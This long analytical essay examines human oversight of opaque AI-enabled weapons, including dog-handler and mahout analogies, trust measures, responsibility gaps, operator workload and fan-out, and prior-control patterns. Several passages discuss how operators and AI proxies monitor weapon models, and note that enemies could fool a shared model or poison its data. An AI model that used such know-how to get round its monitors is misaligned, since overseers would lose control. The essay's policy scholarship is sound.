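Wood complains that officials write about "trustworthy AI" as if trust were a single quantity. He prefers a scheme by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe it as a self-report measure, in which people rate a robot or other agent on a list of words. The list began with 62 items, which they cut to 32 and then 16, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). The items fall under four dimensions: capable and reliable, which make up performance trust, and ethical and sincere, which make up moral trust.

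| Dimension | Items that people rate | How the munition might earn this trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | It finds tanks in tests |
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | It still finds them in rain, dust and evening light |
| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | It holds back when the target is unclear or civilians are near |
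| Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Wood doubts that it can |

These kinds of trust can conflict. A munition that always finds and hits vehicles may do so regardless of who is standing beside them. Another may strike less often because its designers made it hold back, and Wood would call it less reliable at striking but more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army would trust in a war with an equal opponent.

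Wood thinks an opaque system can earn three of the four kinds of trust. Enough successful tests would show that it is capable and reliable, and consistent restraint would justify calling it ethical, though he admits that the word is awkward for a machine. The exception is sincerity, because engineers can program a machine to show signs of it, but a soldier who knows the signs were programmed may not believe them. Wood considers this a real loss because sincerity can make the other kinds of trust more stable.

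Experimental results suggest that people may not separate the four dimensions of trust so neatly. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, which varied the scenario, the dimension of trust and whether the robot's behaviour changed for better or worse. Ratings on all four scales shifted with the robot's behaviour, but the pattern fitted two dimensions better, with reliable and capable in one and ethical and sincere in the other. If soldiers think the same way, they may have trouble seeing a machine as ethical when it cannot seem sincere.

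The number of dimensions is unsettled. Slides from the Origen Workshop describe a later exercise in which people sorted 41 trust-related words and phrases into as many groups as they liked. This produced five clusters, including a new one with words such as "caring" and "kind". A later version of the measure also has a moral dimension called "transparent". The word probably refers more to candour than to readable inner workings, but its inclusion suggests that many people connect trust with openness more closely than Wood does.

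All these scales measure how trustworthy a machine seems. The scheme helps identify what kind of trust a soldier has in a system, but someone must still compare that trust with the system's record.

### Why a dog, and not a child or a centaur

Some writers have compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who also act on their own and whom courts may be unable to hold responsible. Wood rejects the comparison because the moral horror of using children in war affects the whole discussion, and because frightened children are much less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use. Crootof also sees legal differences. States ban child soldiers mainly to protect the children, a reason that does not apply to machines. A commander who uses child soldiers commits a war crime by recruiting them, which makes someone clearly liable, whereas merely fielding an autonomous weapon is not a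 crime.

The centaur, half human and half horse, is more popular among military writers. It stands for a person and a machine working as one, like chess players who compete with a computer's help. Wood accepts that the idea has improved human-machine teaming, but he thinks it hides the main danger of an autonomous system, which is that it may do something its operator never intended. People also trust an extension of themselves differently from a separate partner. And the operator of an autonomous system often lacks the moment-to-moment control that a centaur's human half presumably has.

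A dog is separate from its handler and can disobey, but training makes it dependable most of the time. Training also affects how the dog does a job. Wood imagines telling two Labradors to fetch. The one trained for hunting runs straight at the object, while the one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure its owner is safe. Both would pass a test that checked only whether they brought the object back. The lieutenant similarly needs to know more than the munition's hit rate, because two munitions with the same hit rate might behave very differently when a school bus drives past the tank.

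### The handler's work, from design to repair

The handler has little to do at the design stage. Wood thinks most design choices matter less to the team than what happens later, though engineers can help by building systems whose processes a handler can inspect. The handler does not need to know in mechanical detail why the system acts as it does.

Her main work begins in training. Wood says writers on teaming often neglect this stage because they assume the machine arrives ready-made. He wants the future handler to see the data, watch the system make mistakes, learn how its trainers correct them, and try to trick or break it herself. The lieutenant might show the network tractors under camouflage nets, burnt-out tanks and tanks half hidden by smoke, and note which of them fool it. She would learn where it fails and that a new environment can always produce failures nobody has seen. Wood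 argues that someone who simply buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey, and an army that buys a finished system will not know which warning signs to look for.

Even trainers who know their animals well can misjudge what they have taught them. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. As Crootof recounts, the trainers practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, but German tanks ran on petrol, so in battle the dogs sought out the familiar smell of Soviet tanks. Following Wood's advice to try to break the system might have exposed the error, but only if someone had thought to test the dogs with a petrol engine.

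On operations, the handler decides whether to release the system. A commander may order the lieutenant to attack the column, but on Wood's account she must judge whether the law of war allows her to use this munition in this valley. If she expects it to endanger too many civilians, her job is to halt the strike. This gives her more authority than a supervisor who may only veto individual targets, and she exercises it before she is short of time. Wood also expects her experience to give her better "gut feelings", which she can act on faster than she could read an explanation. The claim is plausible, but she can act just as quickly on a mistaken feeling. If she has no link to the munition after launch, a case Wood took up in 2025, her instincts can help only before she releases it.

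Afterwards she helps to write the report, diagnose faults and repair the system. Wood wants her to have a say in any retraining because she knows the system and answers for its mistakes. These roles would restore two of Sheridan's steps that opacity weakens. She would learn something of what engineers taught the machine by taking part in training, and more about why it failed by helping with repairs.

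It would also be expensive. In 2024 Wood called for dedicated handlers for individual systems, or possibly for small groups of linked ones, whereas the US Army trains its drone specialists on many kinds of drone in 15 weeks. A company may refuse to show the lieutenant its training data because it regards the data as a trade secret. Each update to the network would also make some of her experience outdated. Wood describes his account as a sketch and leaves the institutional problems to later work with policy-makers and soldiers.

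### What explanations can add

Wood thinks explanations are most useful to engineers, who have time to study them when they design a system or look for the cause of a fault. During an attack, he argues, their value depends on whether anyone is there to read them, and an explanation cannot help once the weapon is beyond its operator's control. The operator also cannot review all the explanations beforehand, because nobody knows from what angle or in what light the weapon will meet its target. Any list of possibilities short enough to use would leave out cases that matter.

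An operator in or on the loop could read an explanation, but Wood argues that one short enough to read in combat will probably omit some of the subtle factors behind the decision. A complete explanation may require a computer scientist's training and more time than the operator has. He also worries that commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that one course is enough for several similar systems. Explainability could then become a "check box" that makes a weapon look safe while nobody trains proper handlers for it.

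By 2026 Wood was somewhat more favourable to explanations. He allows that they might help a handler who already knows the system to predict it better, though they might also lull her into ignoring a justified doubt. He leaves the question to experiments on real teams. Explanations and familiarity may be less separate than his argument suggests. If the lieutenant saw which parts of the image had influenced each of a thousand test classifications, she might learn the network's tendencies sooner than if she saw only the labels.

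### War elephants

A separate proposal divides the handler's work among several people and machines. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) use the mahout, who trains and steers an elephant, as their model. They credit Pyrrhus, a Greek king who fought Rome, with separating two jobs in battle, so that the mahout controlled the elephant while soldiers in a tower on its back fought. Dreany works at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, and Feldman and Dant work at a defence contractor.

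In their scheme, warfighters supervise the weapons and concentrate on the mission. "AI operators", the modern mahouts, watch the software that runs the weapons. Each weapon has several models available, with different designs or training data. The operators compare the models' behaviour as events unfold, and if one begins to fail, they swap in another, change to simpler rule-based software or switch the AI off. Feldman and colleagues want this variety partly because, if every drone runs the same model, an enemy who finds one way to fool it can defeat them all.

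Because jamming may cut the operators off from the weapons, engineers would train additional AI systems, called proxies, on the operators' decisions in exercises and live use. If communications failed, the proxies would take over and try to manage the weapons as the operators would. Feldman and colleagues accept that the proxies may drift away from the rules of engagement, so they add ordinary rule-based software as a failsafe. It would step in depending on how the AI was behaving and how long it had gone without human supervision. If many models showed the same anomaly at once, or the information was ambiguous, it could make the weapons disengage or withdraw from the battle.

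Suppose the lieutenant had such a team behind her. A mahout at headquarters might notice that the network was reacting strangely to wet foliage and switch her munition to a model trained in forests. She could then concentrate on the column and the villagers without also having to judge the machine, but she would have to trust a colleague whose reasons she would not have time to check.

Feldman and colleagues differ from Wood on several points. They build on the centaur, which Wood finds misleading, and they want operators to see displays of a network's inner activity, whereas Wood relies mainly on familiarity with its behaviour. Their mahout also resembles a supervisor in some respects, because he monitors and intervenes but does not decide to attack. Swapping models could make the system more robust, but an operator who must learn five models will know each less well than a handler who must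 learn only one.

The proxy raises a harder problem because it is one opaque system monitoring another. It learned from operators in situations where they still had communications, so its training may be weakest in the conditions in which it takes over. The failsafe is therefore probably more dependable. It works by prior control, since people write its rules before the mission. It suits the lieutenant's munition, which can usually break off without harming anyone, but a gun that withdrew while missiles were approaching would leave its ship undefended.

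Feldman and colleagues support the proposal with history and the success of human-computer teams in chess, but they do not test it on soldiers. The history they cite also includes many failures. In 266 BC the defenders of Megara set fire to pigs covered in tar and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. The besieging king learned that his elephants needed retraining only by losing the siege. He then sensibly had them kept with pigs to get them used to the animals.

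### Where the comparison fails

Wood lists several differences between machines and dogs, the most serious being that machines can share software. A fault in one network can affect every munition that carries it, whereas a dog that misjudges a situation may bite one person. Wood concludes that armed forces must tie AI systems to their handlers much more closely than dogs are tied to theirs. He does not explain how one handler could be tied that closely to a hundred munitions, and familiarity alone will not help her if they all make the same mistake within a minute.

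Machines also fail for different reasons than dogs do. A dog may misbehave out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of bad training data, a programming error or enemy jamming. A machine's mistake may also reveal a defect throughout the system, whereas a dog's is usually limited to the moment. Wood infers that handlers must learn to look for different signs. This weakens the analogy where he needs it most, because a handler can recognise fear in a dog partly from having felt fear herself, but she has no similar experience to help her recognise a network whose data an enemy has poisoned.

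Attachment is another problem, because soldiers are supposed to be willing to lose machines to save people. Wood cites a news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought his robot, "Scooby-Doo", to a repair shop in tears and asked whether it could be rebuilt. Another soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing a handler with an AI program that engineers can load into different vehicles, so that she keeps the program if she loses a vehicle. This would suit the lieutenant's munition, which she loses every time she uses it. He expects every generation of soldiers to have trouble balancing closeness and detachment.

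Crootof writes that animals are in many ways the best comparison for autonomous weapons. They act independently, nobody can teach them the law of war, and armies manage their unpredictability by training them extensively and limiting their tasks. But the comparison is of little use to lawyers, because there is no international law of animal combatants. Crootof reports that the only treaty on armed conflict that mentions animals in war bans booby traps attached to them or their carcasses.

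She also thinks that the analogy makes weapons seem more independent than they are. Engineers can rewrite a weapon's algorithm, operators can put it into a less autonomous mode, and an enemy who hacks it may gain complete control, none of which is possible with a dog. People who picture a single animal may also overlook systems that have no single body, such as a network of sensors, vehicles and central software, no part of which is an autonomous weapon by itself. Wood can reply that he offers the analogy as a starting point for training and teamwork, not as a source of law. That answers the complaint about missing treaties, but it leaves open who in an army should be the handler of a network spread over thirty vehicles and two command posts.

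Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, object to the comparison more generally. Writing about humanoid robots, they argue that animals are a misleading guide to the robots' moral status, to legal liability and to how our treatment of robots affects our treatment of one another. Their main reason, according to a University of Bergen summary, is that animals suffer and robots do not, although both can be trained, help or harm people, and inspire attachment. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a blog that defends the analogy, notes that people usually have in mind domesticated animals such as the sheepdog, which is both a family pet and a farm worker.

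Much of Johnson and Verdicchio's case does not undermine Wood's proposal, though he does not respond to them by name. He claims no moral status for weapons and warns handlers against giving them undue moral weight. Their point about liability is a bigger problem for him, because he uses the dog handler to explain why a person should answer for a machine.

Wood's choice of the word "collaborator" is easier to attack. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that people collaborate only with partners of roughly similar status, who can act intentionally and bear responsibility. People always choose a machine's ends, even if it chooses the means, and their interests may differ from those of whoever works beside it. In the lieutenant's case, a manufacturer may have set the munition to accept doubtful targets because the buyer wanted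 a high hit rate. If she thinks of the munition as a loyal teammate, she is less likely to ask who chose that setting.

Wood mentions the paper only as a critical view, but he does offer a reply of sorts. He says it does not matter whether AI systems really are agents, because what counts is that handlers should view them as partners. Yet he also insists that handlers must understand the systems are not agents, at least for now. A soldier could perhaps hold both views, as sailors do when they call a ship "she". But the practical benefit Wood wants is for people to treat the machine with caution, and an instructor could teach that without calling the machine a comrade.

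### Who answers for the machine

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does serious harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Crootof explains that the gap arises in criminal law because a war crime requires someone to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. If a commander deploys an autonomous weapon in good faith and it unexpectedly destroys a hospital, courts will treat the destruction as an accident. Lawmakers could make commanders criminally liable for negligence, but Crootof thinks it unjust to punish people for what they could not predict. She would make the state pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The British government denies that autonomy leaves any gap in the law of war, which it considers flexible enough to cover new weapons.

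Wood would fill the responsibility gap by holding the handler responsible. When a combat assault dog attacks the wrong person, the handler answers for it, because judging when to take off the muzzle is a central part of the job. In 2024 Wood acknowledged that the law on animal combatants is incomplete, but he still thought it reasonable to hold handlers responsible.

*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training card produced with Britain's defence laboratory, uses a similar comparison from the ethicist Deane Baker but spreads the blame more widely. Suppose a neighbour asks you to look after a dog and leaves a note about its meals. You are responsible for the dog while you have it, but if the neighbour didn't mention that it hates postmen and it bites one, you share the blame. The card also suggests questions for the dog's trainer or even its breeder. For the munition, the questions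 would go to the company that trained the network, the testers who passed it and the officials who bought it.

The handler's role could narrow the legal gap, which merely naming a responsible person cannot do. If the lieutenant learned in training that her munition mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles in haze, and she releases it in haze near a hospital, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless because she foresaw the danger. An operator who knew nothing of the fault would have a better defence. But if nobody has discovered the fault, the handler has no such knowledge, and the harm is still the kind of accident Crootof describes. Handlers who expect to be prosecuted for what they knew may also become reluctant to record their doubts.

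In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that a person in a highly automated system may take the moral and legal blame for events she had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, points out that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and leaves its operator to bear the harm. Elish's cases include accidents that human-factors researchers cite as failures of situation awareness. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones*, on Memex, gives as examples the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

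A handler would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because she is the person nearest to the weapon and her job description makes her answerable for it. Wood does not discuss Elish's idea, but his proposal offers a partial reply. He would give the handler a part in training, the authority to refuse and a say in repairs, so that she has some real influence over what she answers for.

The strength of that reply depends on whether an army grants those powers in practice. If the lieutenant first worked with the munition a week ago, its software was updated last night, and refusing to launch would damage her career, calling her a handler only makes her easier to blame. The Pentagon already says that operators and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, but its directive gives operators no right to attend a system's training or take part in its repair.

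## The argument that people are too slow, and the replies

The speed objection is that human oversight is only for show in high-tempo operations, because a handler with full authority to call off an attack, or a supervisor with a veto, has no time to use it. A person makes an engagement safer only if she can notice that something is wrong, judge what to do and act before the weapon takes effect. If noticing takes her two seconds, judging six and pressing the button one, and the weapon takes effect in less than nine seconds, she cannot stop it in time.

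A person fast enough to intervene would help only if her judgment were also better than what the system would have done without her. The objection that people are too slow also applies only to what she does after activation. It is therefore a bigger problem for a supervisor, who monitors the system and intervenes, than for a handler, who decides whether to release it.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a student paper written by a US Navy commander for the Naval War College, opens with a short story that illustrates the objection that people are too slow. An American destroyer is sailing past Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. Its Aegis weapon system can fire on its own, but the captain has set it to wait for an operator's permission, which is normal in peacetime, because an accidental shot could bring the United States and China closer to war. When the general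 alarm sounds, missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. The story is fiction, so it shows how one officer sees the danger but is not evidence of how often it arises.

### Three ways to run out of time

The destroyer's crew have a *deadline problem*, meaning they have too little time to make a single decision. They would have this problem even if those missiles were the only thing on their screens.

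An operator has a *workload problem* when she has time for any one decision but not for all of them. Adding staff may solve this, but it would not have given the destroyer more time.

The *rivalry problem* arises when an opponent gains by removing the human. Suppose two navies both require an officer's permission to fire. Either could save a few seconds by dropping the requirement, and each knows that the other could, so both may drop it even if both think officers judge better than machines. Montgomery makes part of this argument when she says that American forces must reconsider their doctrine on autonomous weapons to remain competitive. But an opponent gains only if the person is what slows the engagement down. If a munition takes 20 minutes to reach a valley, a 12-second approval adds very little delay.

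People who agree that time is short still disagree about what to do. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes military AI working in decision cycles "where seconds matter", in which commanders must act faster than experience allows. Montgomery wants forces to build enough trust to let machines act on their own. He wants rules requiring a person to verify lethal actions, especially where non-combatants are likely to die.

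### Sixty alerts in ten minutes

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how the workload problem develops. One supervisor watches three systems. Each raises an alert every 30 seconds, and each alert takes her 12 seconds to judge. In ten minutes the systems raise 60 alerts, and she can judge 50. Several things can happen to the other ten:

- If the systems need her approval, they do nothing about those ten. Ten targets escape, or ten missiles get through.
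- If she has only a veto, the systems act on all ten unexamined. Should their mistakes be spread evenly among the alerts, a sixth of the mistakes will get past her however well she judges the rest.
- She can hurry. At ten seconds each she would get through all 60, perhaps less accurately.
- Someone else, or another program, can sort the alerts and show her only the important ones. She then depends on the sorting.
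- The ten can wait.

If the alerts arrive evenly, one every 10 seconds, she falls two seconds further behind with each, and the sixtieth waits almost two minutes. If every alert needs an answer within 20 seconds and she takes them strictly in order, she will be late for the sixth and every alert after it, even if she never pauses. She would answer far more alerts on time by skipping those that have expired, but some of those may be attacks she should have stopped.

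The example also understates how hard her job is, because it assumes that she never tires and that the alerts are evenly spaced. A column of tanks that suddenly scatters could set off all three systems at once.

### How many machines one person can manage

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can manage at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one measure of how much attention a robot demands. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), then tested a simple formula on simulated search robots. (This is the computer scientist Stephen Bart Wood, not the philosopher who proposed handlers.)

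fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a machine works usefully after a command, until it stops making progress or gets a new command. Interaction time is how long the person takes to deal with the machine. In the example above, 30 divided by 12 gives a fan-out of 2.5, so the supervisor can manage two systems with time to spare but not three. A car has a fan-out of about one, because the driver has to steer for nearly as long as it moves. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

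The formula uses average times and treats the machines as similar and independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues also rely on independence assumptions when they predict a robot team's performance in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*. Simple use of the formula also assumes that interaction time stays the same as the team grows, which Olsen and Wood doubt. They divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. An operator with more robots has more to check and more situations to recall, so the figure of 2.5 is probably too high.

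People also leave machines alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood at first timed how long simulated robots could run unattended, but this consistently overestimated how long people left them alone. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots before they got stuck, and often gave them short, easy tasks because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The study found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out, and that the further the operator's estimate is from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out falls below its upper limit.

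An operator who cannot tell why a network fails has little basis for judging when to look away. A handler who knows the system well might judge this better, and so manage more machines than a supervisor with the same screens, though this would not help an army that wants one handler per system. Fan-out also measures only how many machines a person can keep busy, which does not show whether she can keep them safe. An unattended munition may attack, rather than stopping at a rock as a simulated robot does.

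### Faster judgment

One reply is to speed up the person. Wood expects a handler to judge faster by gut feeling than by reading an explanation. If training cut her judging time from 12 seconds per alert to eight, she could deal with all 60 alerts in eight minutes, and fan-out would rise from 2.5 to 3.75.

Training of this kind can therefore ease a workload problem. It helps operators meet a deadline only if the deadline is longer than human reaction time, and it does not remove the rivalry problem, because an opponent who uses no operator will still be faster.

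Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a larger case for trained intuition. They draw on Aristotle's idea that a virtuous person sees what a situation requires without working through rules. They also treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete and rest restores. A veteran uses less of it on each decision than a novice. On their account, a commander should normally avoid opaque systems, but should consider one if working without it would exhaust the judgment she needs for coming decisions and neither simpler systems nor subordinates can take over enough of the work.

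Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can cope with an enemy's current build-up but not with a second front as well. She might let an opaque system launch interceptors when preset conditions occur, and save her judgment for everything else. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but choosing the system and its limits also takes judgment, and a tired commander has to notice that she is tired. Wood and Rebera rely on her honesty and courage here, and would have her superiors withhold such systems from commanders who lack these qualities. They accept that a person on the loop may be too slow to intervene, as people are in high-frequency trading.

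They also stress that many good human traits cannot be measured. That may be true of courage, but an army can count how often a handler's quick decisions were right and compare them with her slower decisions and with the system's results when it acts alone. Without such a count, nobody can tell whether a handler who decides in eight seconds is using her judgment or just approving everything.

### Deciding before the launch

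People can also make their decisions before they are under time pressure. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) accepts, as Boardman and McNeish do, that live control is sometimes impossible, and adds the case of a machine that must stay silent to avoid detection. It describes five patterns of control, each of which requires the person to have something different in mind.

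| Pattern | What the person does | What she needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time control | Directs the machine as it works, or steps in when necessary | Situation awareness | A soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | Shares that work with a team | Situation awareness spread across the team | A crew operates a Reaper drone |
| Prior control | Gives precise instructions and leaves the machine to follow them | Anticipatory awareness, an accurate picture of what the machine will meet | A Harpy munition hunts for a radar |
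| Goal-based control | Sets a goal and lets the machine choose how to reach it | Anticipatory awareness, and an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions | Fictional drones in the film *Slaughterbots* hunt people by their faces |
| Human-machine teaming | Works alongside the machine and coordinates with it when needed | Justified trust in the team | Two soldiers and two robot dogs search a house |

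A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator work side by side at a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them has to know everything, as long as they know enough between them and talk to one another. Sharing the work helps when there is too much for one person to do, but talking takes time, so it may make matters worse when a decision is needed quickly. The crew also depend on a reliable satellite link.

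The Harpy's user tells it to attack a radar with a particular signature. It then searches for up to two hours and attacks without further instructions. Its designers limited the search time so that the user has to predict events only two hours ahead, and they did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the Harpy under human control if its user correctly predicts what will happen in those two hours.

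Prior control of this kind addresses the deadline problem because nobody has to decide anything during the attack. It also reduces workload, though someone still has to plan each mission. An opponent would gain much less by removing the operator, since the weapon already acts without waiting for an operator's decision. An opponent that set looser limits might still have an advantage.

The lieutenant's munition falls between prior and goal-based control. "Attack tanks in this valley" sounds as precise as the Harpy's instruction, but a network determines what counts as a tank, so she needs to understand how it behaves. Van Diggelen and colleagues say this understanding need not include the details of its algorithms, just as drivers can use a navigation system without knowing how it plans a route. Such understanding is close to what a handler learns, although they expect explainable AI to help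 supply it.

They reject the *Slaughterbots* drones because an operator is unlikely to know how such a drone would treat lookalikes, half-hidden faces or bystanders. The lieutenant faces similar questions about tractors and half-hidden tanks, and she would need good test results to answer them. Teaming might one day let her leave the munition alone for a while and still help it when something unexpected happened, but van Diggelen and colleagues think AI is not yet capable of such teaming.

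### Extending a will or offloading it

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can exercise control in advance, even over weapons that nobody can recall. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people can keep control by staying in the policy loop.

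People can limit the weapon itself, its surroundings and its choice of targets. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away, and one with a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its user should keep it away from building sites, and might release it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She could also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or give it a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike.

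A system is "will-extending" when its user decides what she wants to hit, knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and sets its limits accordingly. It is "will-offloading" when people defer to it instead of deciding for themselves. Wood's main example of this is software that recommends targets. He thinks a person who simply accepts the recommendations has no meaningful control, even if she approves every strike. He adds that good design and training can prevent this.

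On this view, a lieutenant who spends an hour setting a munition's limits and then loses contact with it may have more influence over the attack than an analyst who approves 50 alerts, spending 12 seconds on each.

Wood is defending control and responsibility, which are different from safety. If the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer despite its user's precautions, he says the user still had control, just as a soldier controls a grenade he throws into a building without being sure who is inside. That may settle who is responsible for the strike, but it doesn't make the bulldozer's driver any safer. Grenades are also a poor comparison for opaque systems. Soldiers can't predict where each fragment will go, but they know roughly how far the fragments fly, whereas a network's mistakes may follow a pattern that nobody has found. Wood concedes that opaque AI can make a weapon less predictable, and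 that its user may then be unable to limit its effects as the law requires. As in 2024, he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

### Miller's case for prohibition

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would prohibit lethal weapons that operators cannot override after activation. He argues that only people can recognise moral principles and act on them, and that a machine can at best follow physical stand-ins for those principles, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in light-blue uniforms with nobody else nearby. He doubts that any set of stand-ins will match good human judgment in war, partly because the harm an attack may lawfully cause depends on what is at stake in the battle. He also sees little reason to design a weapon without an override when the designers could include one.

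A weapon might have no override because jamming could block the signal or because the signal would reveal the weapon. Miller's rule would presumably prohibit a version of the Harpy that nobody could recall, whereas van Diggelen and colleagues accept prior control for such a weapon in a predictable setting.

Miller thinks weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable in some circumstances. They are easiest to accept when people have enough time and information to judge every target. He also considers a mass attack, for example by many enemy fighter aircraft. Nobody can judge each attacker separately, but someone can decide whether the system should start firing and can stop it at any point. The system might still mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.

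Miller's hardest case has a single attacker. The operator could physically override the weapon, but could not reach a reliable judgment in time. Civilians near the target may die if the weapon fires, and many more will die if it wrongly fails to fire. Miller calls this an acute dilemma and thinks using the weapon could be justified, depending on the stakes.

By the test at the start of this section, the operator in that last case adds almost nothing, because she cannot tell whether to press her button. Much of what would make the weapon acceptable comes from prior control. Miller himself mentions small payloads, short range, the absence of civilians and a ban on learning during the mission, and he wants commanders to plan such uses in advance and share responsibility for them.

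His rule is more persuasive for slow weapons. A Harpy may search for two hours, long enough for its user to learn that its target radar is now beside a field hospital. If a safe link is available, lack of time does not justify leaving out the override.

### Slowing down, or staying where things are predictable

Commanders can also reduce the tempo. If the supervisor in the example gives up one of her three systems, 40 alerts arrive in ten minutes and she can judge them all in eight, but she loses a third of her coverage. If she keeps all three and each raises an alert every 36 seconds instead of every 30, she can judge all 50 that arrive. Software could slow the alerts by combining them or by making a munition circle until she answers.

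Circling uses fuel and gives the enemy longer to shoot the munition down. The tanks may also escape, or drive into a village where an attack would be worse. Slowing down therefore solves a workload problem but has drawbacks. It solves a deadline problem only if the force can wait, and a ship facing an incoming missile cannot. It also makes the rivalry problem worse unless the opponent slows down too. Even so, Montgomery's captain had a good reason to make his ship slower to fire, because he was not at war and a mistaken shot might have started a war.

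Using weapons only where few surprises are likely also reduces the need for quick decisions. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), points out that people set the parameters of close-in guns and loitering munitions before activating them. For example, the guns' operators choose the minimum and maximum speeds of the objects to attack. These limits make a gun predictable, but they do not stop it from destroying a friendly aircraft that fits the profile.

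Confining a weapon also has military drawbacks. An army may need the weapon in a town where its rules forbid it, and an enemy who learns the rules can protect tanks by parking them among tractors. Wood acknowledges that with cautious targeting settings, the weapon attacks fewer wrong targets but misses more of the right ones. A place may also be less predictable than it looked in trials. Schraagen compares military AI with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and warns that drones tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for war.

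### Conditions nobody foresaw

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a person who sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude. She plans a route that avoids the sacred buildings, and the drone follows it exactly. On the way it meets a funeral procession, for which she has given no instructions. Her plan gave her control over the drone only while conditions in the village were as she expected.

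That drone could be entirely transparent, but with an opaque system, the person who sets the limits has to predict its behaviour as well as the situation. Suppose the lieutenant does think of a funeral procession. She has no written rule from which to work out how the network would classify a line of slow vehicles, so she has to look for a test that resembled a procession, and there may not have been one. If she does not think of a procession, she will not look for such a test. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that users may be unable to set limits that guard against an opaque system's mistakes, because they do not know what mistakes it could make or why.

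Some limits depend less than others on knowing what errors the network makes. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from building sites works only because someone discovered that it mistakes bulldozers for tanks. If it also mistakes a kind of irrigation machine for a tank, and nobody knows, that rule gives no protection against the second error. A small warhead, a short flight and an area that people have left reduce the harm whatever the network gets wrong. For an opaque system, these blunt limits are the more dependable form of prior control, though they also rule out the most missions.

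A handler who tries to fool the system in training can find some unknown mistakes and set narrower limits, but she can't do this for conditions that nobody has imagined. Someone watching at the time might recognise a funeral procession at once and call the munition off, if she had a working link and enough time. An AI proxy would react faster, but its training might not have included funerals either.

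## What studies of dog handlers show

The handler model depends on the testable claim that someone who knows an opaque partner well can tell when to believe it. Most of the evidence comes from dogs that search for explosives or drugs, because an experimenter can hide a known number of samples and count how many a team finds. These experiments do not measure how well handlers judge when to release combat assault dogs, which Wood uses as a model.

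A detection dog signals a find with a trained alert, such as sitting, lying down or barking. Its handler must recognise and announce the alert. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, point out that the handler's call determines the outcome in practice, so the team can reach the wrong result even when the dog responds correctly.

### How a team earns its certificate

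Dogs and handlers are usually certified as a pair. IPCA (2025), which sets a certification standard for explosives dogs, tests a "detection team". An official hides up to three stashes of explosive, or none, among 10 to 20 containers. The handler tells the official what the dog's alert will look like. A find counts only if the handler says "alert" and identifies the place, and a single false alert may fail the team.

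Detection dog teams need high scores to pass their tests. ANSI/ASB Standard 092, an American national standard for explosives dogs, requires a team to find 90 percent of the targets and keep its false-alert rate below 10 percent. The North American Police Working Dog Association requires a score of 91.6 percent and allows one miss, according to Karpinsky and colleagues. The U.S. Army certifies its teams annually and expects explosives dogs to maintain a 95 percent hit rate.

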